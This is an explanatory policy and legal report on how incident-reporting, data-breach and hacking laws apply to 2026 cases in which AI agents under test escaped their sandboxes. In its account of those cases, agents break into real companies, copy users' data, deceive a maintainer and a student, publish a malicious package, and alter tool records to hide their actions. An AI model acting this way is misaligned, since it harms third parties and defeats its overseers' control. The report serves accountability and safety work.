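Nobody died or was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the deception clause could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of that clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the attack was arguably not reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

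KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also read the exception this narrowly.

The evidence of deception is also stronger now than in July, when Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR reported that agents had altered tool records in about 7% of transcripts 16 days after the Cal OES official spoke.

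The remaining requirement is a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries. I think the attack comes closer to meeting it than they suggest. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, and hundreds of agents joined this attack knowing that it was out of scope. But Cal OES does not seem to have changed its mind, since it later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

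Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer often can't tell whether an incident shows increased risk until someone investigates it, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation.

Even when an incident must be reported, the report can contain little detail. The state's form has to cover only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to list the victims or say whether it has warned them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, therefore lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

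The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets the first deadline as 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether any developer has filed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

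Members of the public, including victims, can file reports through the same portal as developers, which is described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Other parts of SB 53 may fit the OpenAI case better than the incident definition. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must follow their own published safety frameworks, which have to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They must also send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

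Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Someone could make the same kind of claim about June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue, but its success would depend on how precisely the framework describes what staff must do.

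SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, but only if they report to certain recipients, including the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the matter. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among them. If an OpenAI employee thinks a victim has not been warned, and the danger is catastrophic or the company has broken SB 53, the law would protect the employee more clearly for telling the attorney general than for telling METR.

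The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of an incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to postpone a report by keeping an investigation open. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and victims can't sue under the act.

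The act takes effect too late to cover anything that happened in 2026, and its definition would have left out most of these incidents anyway. The New York office may consider requiring more information by regulation, including information from after an incident. Illinois' SB 315 uses the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, so it would also leave out most of these incidents.

### The EU AI Act

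*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". A general-purpose model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that reads strangers' personal data could plausibly cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

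The code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines. According to BCLP, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Other deadlines run up to 15 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) states that signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties and the root cause, which is far more than California requires.

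OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta refused to. Meta still has the duty under Article 55, so if its Muse Spark incident qualifies, Meta has to report it "without undue delay". It has not committed to the code's deadlines.

It is less clear whether the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers models that a company is still testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out. OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face, was never meant for sale. But according to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the act, providers should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident.

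OpenAI could argue that the research model falls outside the duty. That argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that took part in the same attack. The act also has a general exception for research and testing before release, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A hacking test that reaches real companies arguably meets that description, although the phrase "real-world conditions" was written with planned trials in mind.

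The Commission's detailed draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle this question. Freshfields points out that the draft covers only Article 73, which sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems. Latham & Watkins gives that duty's deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 if someone may have died and two for the most serious disruptions, but these deadlines don't apply to Article 55 reports.

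OpenAI has filed at least one EU incident report, about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay".

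If a dormant wiki merits a report, a days-long intrusion into Hugging Face's production servers surely does too, yet no formal filing on the intrusion is public. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before going public. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion within about a day of discovering it, and Anthropic told the Commission about its own incidents within six days. An informal message may still not count as the report that Article 55 requires.

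The Commission could not have fined either company at that point. Its powers over these providers began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand documents, get access to models and order corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fine or formal investigation over the summer's incidents was public by early December.

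### Data-breach rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The definition doesn't depend on the intruder's motive or on whether the intruder was human. The UK GDPR uses the same definition.

The duty to report belongs to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them directly, without undue delay.

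In Anthropic's incident B, the controller was the company whose users' emails and chats the agent had copied. If the GDPR covers that company, the reporting period probably began with Anthropic's message of 27 July, because the company had noticed nothing before then. It would then have had until 30 July to file a report, which would have to include the approximate number of people and records involved and the consequences it expected. Anthropic's transcripts contained much of this information, including the count of 433 users.

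Anthropic had no obvious duty under these rules to report the company's breach, because the rules require no separate notice from whoever took the data. A tester that keeps the copied addresses in its transcripts is also handling personal data, though, and would have to report it if somebody stole the addresses from the tester.

The GDPR does require one kind of warning between companies. A firm that handles personal data on another's behalf (the processor) must tell that other party (the controller) about a breach without undue delay. This could apply to Hugging Face if a customer's private dataset held personal data. The five datasets that agents opened were apparently connected to hacking benchmarks, so they may have held very little personal data.

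California's data-breach law also requires companies to notify residents, but it covers fewer kinds of data, such as identity numbers, medical records, or an email address with its password. Email addresses and chats alone would probably not require notice. The agent's deletion of a user account counts as a breach under the GDPR if it destroyed personal data, but it would not require notice under the California law.

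Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours about an actively exploited flaw in their products, and also to inform affected users. The duty didn't yet apply when OpenAI reported flaws to JFrog in July. It also depends on evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited the flaw, and it isn't clear that a test agent counts as one. A maker should probably file anyway, because waiting for a court to settle the question would leave its other customers exposed.

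### Three cases under the rules

Three kinds of event recurred in the summer's incidents, and the rules treat them very differently. The table assumes that the people and companies involved fall within each law's territorial scope, which is often unclear from the public accounts.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE definition | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads production data at a company | Outside, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that shows higher catastrophic risk | Probably inside, if the model counts as being on the market | The company must report if the data was personal and the breach poses a risk |
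| Strangers run an agent's malicious package | Outside | Possibly inside, because of the break-in that followed | The security vendor must report if its database held personal data at risk |
| An agent tries and fails to deceive a maintainer | Outside | Probably outside | No breach |

**Production data.** Incident B falls outside the state definition because the company's losses were far below $1 billion and the agent did not need to deceive Anthropic to get in. In the EU, it could count either as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code or as a violation of data protection rights. Anthropic discovered the incident on 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 29 July.

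**The malicious package.** In incident A, the agent misled PyPI and the systems that installed its package, but under SB 53 only deception of the developer counts. Under European rules, the answer depends on what happened after the installation. Running hostile code on fourteen isolated scanners is a minor breach, but stealing a vendor's credentials and entering its live database could be a serious one. Anthropic would also need to establish whether Mythos 5 was already on the European market at the time.

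**The attempt on myNetwork** was the most deceptive of the three cases, but it falls outside every duty in the table. SB 53 covers lies to the developer, whereas this agent lied to a maintainer and a student and evaded the rules of AISI, which is not its developer. The European definition requires an incident to lead to one of the listed outcomes, so a failed attack doesn't qualify, even if it failed only because somebody was alert.

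A European rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI would not have helped Demir much. It took effect on 2 August, five days after AISI stopped its runs, and covers only systems intended to interact with people, not hacking agents. None of these reporting rules gave Demir or the maintainer a right to hear from AISI.

### Access that no human intended

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion on purpose, it would likely have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The actual intrusion is a harder case because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it.

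The US law's central offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. The law also makes it an offence to damage a computer recklessly, but only if the access was intentional. A prosecutor would therefore need to show that a person or company intended the access. The agent's own aims can't directly count as that intent, because current law does not treat an AI model as a person who can commit a crime. Lowenstein Sandler writes that what an agent understood may be relevant to whether the harm was foreseeable and the supervision adequate, but does not by itself settle any legal test of intent.

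The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. A person commits its basic offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. The intent need not concern a particular computer, which helps a prosecutor somewhat, because testers do intend their agents to break into computers. But a tester who believes that the agent will attack only the range lacks the required knowledge. The law also punishes reckless damage, but only by someone who knows that what they are doing is unauthorised.

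This defence gets weaker with each incident. A lab that has seen its agents enter strangers' accounts and restarts the same test unchanged can't easily say it didn't expect something similar. OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, but the leaders who restarted the tests in July apparently did not know all the facts. It is uncertain whether a court would combine the knowledge of different employees. No criminal charge over any of the 2026 incidents was public by early December.

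Victims could also sue. The US hacking law allows civil suits, normally for losses of at least $5,000 in a year, but victims must show the same intentional access, and the law excludes claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim fits the facts better because it depends on whether the tester took reasonable care, but many courts limit compensation for purely financial losses. The tester and the developer may also blame each other, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

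Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate legal claim when an agent violates a platform's terms, as AISI's agent did on GitHub. GitHub would then have a claim against whoever accepted the terms, assuming an agent can accept them on its operator's behalf. The maintainer would not have this claim, because they had no contract with AISI.

### What binds AISI

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK has no counterpart to SB 53 or Article 55, and those foreign laws cover model developers and providers, so no AI-specific law required AISI to report the incident. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes the institute as calling it "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action". As far as the public record shows, disclosing the incident was a policy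 choice. AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI may require it to notify them, but the terms on this point are not public.

General law still applies to AISI. The UK GDPR binds government departments, and the regulator has fined them, including the Ministry of Defence in 2023. If the names and addresses in AISI's transcripts leaked, its department would have to assess and report the breach like any other controller. No such leak is publicly known to have occurred in the July incident.

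The hacking law is harder to apply. Prosecutors generally can't charge the Crown (the state as a legal person) unless a statute allows it. Individual civil servants have no general immunity, but they would have committed an offence only if they knew the access was unauthorised, and AISI's staff apparently expected the agents to stay on the range. People can sue the Crown for negligence under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. Demir, who lives in Texas, would probably have to do so in Britain, because US law limits lawsuits against foreign governments.

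Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask AISI's department for records and should normally get an answer within 20 working days. Outsiders have no such right against a private lab. The department can refuse on grounds such as national security, but it has to justify the refusal, and the requester can appeal. Someone could ask, for instance, when AISI told Anthropic.

### Inquiries and the fear of liability

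American states have mostly relied on consumer-protection law, which doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

| Authority | Step | Result public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of 15 states | Demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, 3 August | None |
| Cal OES | Said the Hugging Face hack was below SB 53's threshold, 10 August | No incident report known |
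| Alabama attorney general | Subpoenaed OpenAI, 24 August | None |
| California attorney general | Opened an investigation of OpenAI, announced by early September | None |
| European Commission | Received OpenAI's report on the German wiki, date withheld | None |
| UK or EU data protection regulators | No step public | None |

The coalition formed less than two weeks after OpenAI's first statement (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). It demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then used a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. That may be hard to prove, since Hugging Face was not buying a product from OpenAI when the agents broke in. OpenAI told Insurance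 Journal that it would share a technical report with the relevant authorities (*Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has leverage over OpenAI outside SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, notes that OpenAI accepted binding security commitments when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, including one to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. Bonta could examine whether the committee did its job even if SB 53 required no report.

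All the state inquiries in the table concern OpenAI. There seems to be no comparable public inquiry into Anthropic or Meta, though both disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems. The difference may be fair, because OpenAI's agents did more damage. But Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A lab could therefore decide not to report a small incident that no victim has noticed.

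Investigations can also affect what people write down. City & State PA (2026) reports that attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve a wide range of records, including those on how it discovered the incident. The request protects evidence that victims may need, but employees at every lab also learn from it that a prosecutor may read a frank internal message about a missed warning.

Silence also carries legal risks. In 2022, a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal inquiry and concealing a felony after he hid a data breach. A tester's case would differ if no felony had occurred, but a tester that knew a stolen password worked and said nothing would struggle to defend itself against a negligence claim if somebody then used the password.

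Legislators can make developers less afraid to report without removing liability. Under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. SB 53 has no such clause for incident reports, and the attorney general, who can sue a developer, may also handle those reports. But the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer can publish early and correct mistakes later.

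Lawyers may still want to review every word of a notice to a victim, which delays it. A tester can avoid most of the delay by sending the facts the victim needs for repairs without saying whose fault the intrusion was.

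## What common rules for notification and reporting are forming?

No reporting law gave Demir or the myNetwork maintainer a right to hear from AISI, so both depended on AISI's own view of what it owed them. Labs, institutes and industry groups have been trying to agree on such duties since August. Some of the emerging rules are only repeated practices, which a lab can drop at any time. Most of the rest are written commitments and voluntary guidance. The few that would be binding are still proposals.

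| Document | Kind | Deadline for telling outsiders | Duty to clean up | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's practices for evaluators, 31 August | Written commitment | None | None | In use |
| OpenAI's review of outside testing, 4 August | Written promise | None public | None public | No full results public |
| AISI's revised procedures, 4 August | Written commitment | None | None | Audit results outstanding |
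| Irregular's white paper, August | Written promise | Unknown | Unknown | No publication known |
| Key practices from three US agencies, 16 October | Voluntary guidance | Notice, apparently with no fixed time | Partial | Published |
| SAFE, an industry alliance's reporting scheme, 4 August | Draft of a voluntary commitment | Immediate for affected organisations | Progress report within 90 days | No final version known |
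| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Proposal between governments | None public | None public | British plan for 2027 |

### What testers already do

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published a first statement within about a week of discovering their July incidents, and a much fuller analysis within three months. Each has also worked with METR or agreed to do so. This is enough to create an expectation of disclosure, and any of the three would be breaking with its own past conduct if it now hid an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

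Prompt notification looks less common outside the best-known cases. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists much longer delays. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach that involved a government health portal, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Anthropic took 72 days to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

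IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a ledger of 59 public incidents kept by the security company Manifold Security. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. The ledger also covers incidents outside tests and can't include undisclosed ones, so the median is a rough guide to how quickly testers disclose.

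In its September assessment, Anthropic promised to turn part of this habit into a commitment. It is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour outside its system cards, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". Those criteria do not seem to be public yet, and until they are, outsiders cannot tell whether a report is late or missing. The plan also concerns findings about models, which are useful to researchers, but a company whose database an agent entered still needs to be told directly.

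### Anthropic's practices for evaluators

The most concrete commitment so far is a four-part set of practices that Anthropic published on 31 August. Anthropic follows them internally and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

- **Isolation.** Hacking tests run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the evaluator checks this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope.
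- **Validation before a run.** The evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The evaluator also confirms that the task is solvable.
- **Explicit scope.** Every prompt lists the permitted targets, actions and networks. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
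- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise.

These rules match the known failures well. Checking the configuration would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular. The rule on phrasing addresses a false statement that Mythos 5 had used to justify treating the real internet as simulated. Solvability checks matter because agents in several incidents looked elsewhere after their intended target became unreachable.

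Anthropic recommends that partners test the sandbox "at length" before they begin, but this could be hard to fit into the schedule. According to Irregular, evaluators usually have about 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations before a release. One of Anthropic's problem runs could take 34 hours alone. Unless developers allow more time, evaluators will be under pressure to shorten the checks, and the practices don't set a minimum.

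The practices also don't cover what happens after the monitor ends the run. They set no deadline for telling Anthropic, the host or the affected party, and they don't require anyone to remove what the agent left behind. The omission is surprising, since Anthropic had just spent days trying to reach one of its victims. A single sentence requiring evaluators to report any contact with an outside system the same day would have fixed much of it. Anthropic says it will keep refining the practices, and it is preparing a companion set for partners with access to Mythos 5.

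### What OpenAI, AISI and Irregular promised

In its 4 August statement, OpenAI promised a review within weeks that would establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". The review would also cover how OpenAI agrees on scope with outside testers, decides on requests for internet access, and handles credentials and stop conditions. OpenAI also promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other labs to strengthen shared practices.

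By early December, OpenAI had published only a partial answer. It plans to specify who coordinates notices to affected parties, but has given no deadline. No joint standard from the promised meetings seems to be public, and it is unclear whether the meetings took place.

OpenAI had also made written commitments on incidents before the summer. The framework it published in May 2026 to meet its regulatory obligations covered incident response, and it had earlier told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it aimed for a "rapid, coordinated" response. These commitments were in place in June when staff let the ExploitGym run continue, so another promise is worth little unless it specifies a person, a trigger and a time limit.

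The changes that AISI announced on 4 August are mostly about prevention. Staff must now justify internet access, monitor evaluations live and check that tasks are solvable. None of the changes covers notification or clean-up, although AISI did both in July. A future team with a less cooperative host would therefore have no published standard to follow.

Irregular promised an open white paper on safe hacking tests, and OpenAI said it would take part, but the paper does not appear to be out. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates Irregular's account of the incidents to 14 August and repeats criticism from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who called the account heavy on "marketing spin". Irregular could answer him by including the total number of incidents in the white paper.

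Irregular's case also exposed a gap in contracts. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that an evaluator may discover a faulty configuration months after a test. It argues that clients need a right to learn whether their runs used that configuration, and that each evaluation should leave a record that makes this possible. Such a clause would have obliged Irregular to check every client's runs as soon as Anthropic reported the open connection. It would protect only clients, so a contract should also specify whether the evaluator or the client warns any outsiders affected.

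### The American practices of October

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued the first official guidance written for this kind of incident. NIST's part came from the former Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

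National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the ten practices, which center on the definition of an "SI control incident". Such an incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or on human oversight. The definition doesn't require death, injury or a minimum financial loss. The attempt on myNetwork falls outside every reporting law described above, but it fits this definition because a boundary that AISI intended and never wrote into the prompt is still an implicit limit.

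The agencies advise operators to notify parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. That would cover Modal's customer as well as Hugging Face. Operators should share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders. They should also revoke the credentials an agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels.

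This is the closest any published document comes to a duty to clean up, but it seems to concern mainly the operator's systems and the routes by which an agent could return. The list omits fake accounts, misleading comments and altered public pages. It also omits people whom an agent deceived without entering their systems, so an operator could follow all the advice on notification without ever writing to Demir.

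Some of the other practices seem to respond to particular mistakes of the summer. Before restarting, operators should replay the incident to check that stronger controls would have caught it, which OpenAI did not do on 7 July. They should also have models from a different family cross-check the evidence, whereas Anthropic had Claude review Claude's transcripts.

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary and does not appear to set a deadline in hours or days for any notice. The agencies recommend publishing details "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, which is the main question in a negligence claim.

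Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that the document addresses only organisations that train, evaluate or deploy agents. None of the victims was training or evaluating such an agent at the time of the incident. Mitiga sells security to potential victims, so it has an interest in this argument, but the objection is correct. A company that receives a notice from a lab still has no official advice on what to ask for.

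The same article criticises the definition for treating actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as "instructed". The AISI case raises a similar problem, because one Mythos 5 agent left written instructions that agents in other runs found and used. If the first agent counts as an attacker, the later agents' actions might not count as a control incident. The agencies could avoid this by stating that an agent's actions can still be a control incident when it follows instructions from another agent under test.

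### Sharing between labs, institutes and hosts

The most detailed proposal for sharing findings comes from companies, most of which do not build the leading models. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for comment on 4 August. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

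Participants would report incidents and near misses to the exchange in confidence and notify affected organisations. The exchange would look for control failures that recur across companies, then publish guidance, tests and detection rules. No single company would control it.

SAFE is also the only scheme here with specific deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive lists deadlines of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible data exposure, four business days for reporting to the exchange, and 30 days for publishing a preliminary report. *AI 무단 해킹 막자…엔비디아 등 연합체 '정보공유·대응 지침' 만든다*, a Korean account by 최, adds that participants would have to notify affected organisations immediately when harm occurs and share their remedies within 90 days. They would also have to preserve prompts, tool calls and records of the agent's accounts and permissions.

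Having a victim among the authors may explain why notice comes first. The weakness is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance in August. Hugging Face can promise to report its own agents' failures, but OpenAI had the transcripts of the July attack. Without the large labs, SAFE would collect mostly the victims' evidence about each incident.

The labs have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members and describes an established mechanism for sharing information about threats. The Forum's slides for a government workshop in May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), divide that information into vulnerabilities in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities.

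A containment failure doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The "threats" are attempts to access or manipulate a model, whereas in July the models were the attackers. Members could still report the event as a dangerous capability, but a host needs to know which accounts to suspend, not how capable the agent was. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is a member, but Irregular, AISI, PyPI and Hugging Face are not.

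The Forum has since drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a released model past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities and how easily others could use it. Comments are open until 21 December. The summer's tests ran with the filters off, so they involved no jailbreaks. The industry still has no shared scale for how serious a containment failure is.

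National institutes have so far mostly worked separately. Japan AISI has published a guide to AI incident response based on the premise that incidents are inevitable. It adds two criteria to ordinary practice: whether staff can observe what a system is doing and whether they can contain it. The international network of institutes does not seem to have issued a joint rule on containment failures, although AISI's case involved models from two American companies and victims in more than one country.

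In the United States, NIST plans to extend its core incident guidance to AI, possibly with a separate part on malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plan follows a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted common formats for incident reports and stronger contract terms on notification. Both would help an evaluator that has several clients and now has to negotiate each point separately.

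### What public registers add

A public register gives an incident a stable number and keeps the accounts of it in one place. The best-known example, the AI Incident Database, has separate entries for Anthropic's, AISI's and Meta's incidents. Its entry on the malicious PyPI package, *Incident 1628* (2026), lists both Anthropic's July post and an abridged version of the September assessment, so a reader who finds the withdrawn judgement also finds its replacement. Anthropic's July page does not link to the September assessment.

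The register depends heavily on the press. Of the 16 reports in that entry, 14 come from news outlets and two from Anthropic. Most of the news reports trace back to the same Anthropic post, so they don't independently confirm the incident. The entry dates the incident to 30 July, the day it was disclosed, because Anthropic had not published the date it happened. A researcher who used the register's dates to measure how quickly labs disclose would get a delay of zero days for this incident.

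The database entries also contain small errors. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) gives 26 July as the start of the activity at AISI, a day later than AISI does. Both entries list a bystander's platform, PyPI in one and GitHub in the other, among the AI systems allegedly involved.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise press articles. Its entry on myNetwork, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack*, wrongly names a British government lab as the developer of Anthropic's model. Anyone using the monitor to count incidents by developer would therefore attribute this one to the wrong organisation.

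Registers help readers find and compare incidents, but they can't include what testers haven't published. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four labs disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number is probably more than 80. None of the three register entries above includes the date when the tester warned the victims. If labs sent registers a short standard form with that date, the registers would depend less on journalists taking an interest in a case.

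### Proposals that would bind

Compulsory disclosure is at an early stage. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No text or deadline is public, so it is too early to call it a binding rule. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

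If the compact covers only companies, it will not cover the incident in Burnham's own government. Extending it to state testers would fix this and make it easier for Britain to ask the same of others.

Anthropic has been privately circulating a rival to the main AI bill in the US Congress. The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker, and that Anthropic would rewrite wording that overrode some state laws. The only American reporting duties written for frontier AI are in state laws, so a federal act that displaced them without setting its own reporting rule would leave victims and regulators with less than they have now. Neither bill had passed by early December.

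### Fixed deadlines

Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but he also accepted that a company needs time to close the holes first. In its slides for NIST, the Frontier Model Forum warns against reporting timelines too short for thorough analysis.

The summer's record supports the Forum's position on explanations but not on facts. Anthropic had to withdraw its July explanation of its models' behaviour, but the facts a victim could act on proved accurate. A rule can therefore reasonably require the facts quickly and allow months for the explanation, which is roughly how SAFE's draft works.

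If that draft's periods run from discovery, its 30-day and 90-day deadlines would have changed very little for the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI found in July. All three published well within 30 days and gave fuller accounts within 90, though AISI's October analysis took 87 days. Immediate notice would have changed more, because Anthropic's victims waited over a weekend and some of the people AISI's agents had approached may have waited a week.

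The longest delay was the six months or more before Anthropic found its January incident. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened it, and could make things slightly worse, because a tester can avoid triggering the deadline by not looking. A duty to search old transcripts at fixed intervals would address this more directly, but none of the documents in the table sets one.

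### Near misses

The US agencies define a near miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They invite operators to share near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that near misses are the most valuable reports because breaches become public anyway, while an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary never makes the news. He adds that vulnerability disclosure suits agents poorly because there is often no flaw to patch.

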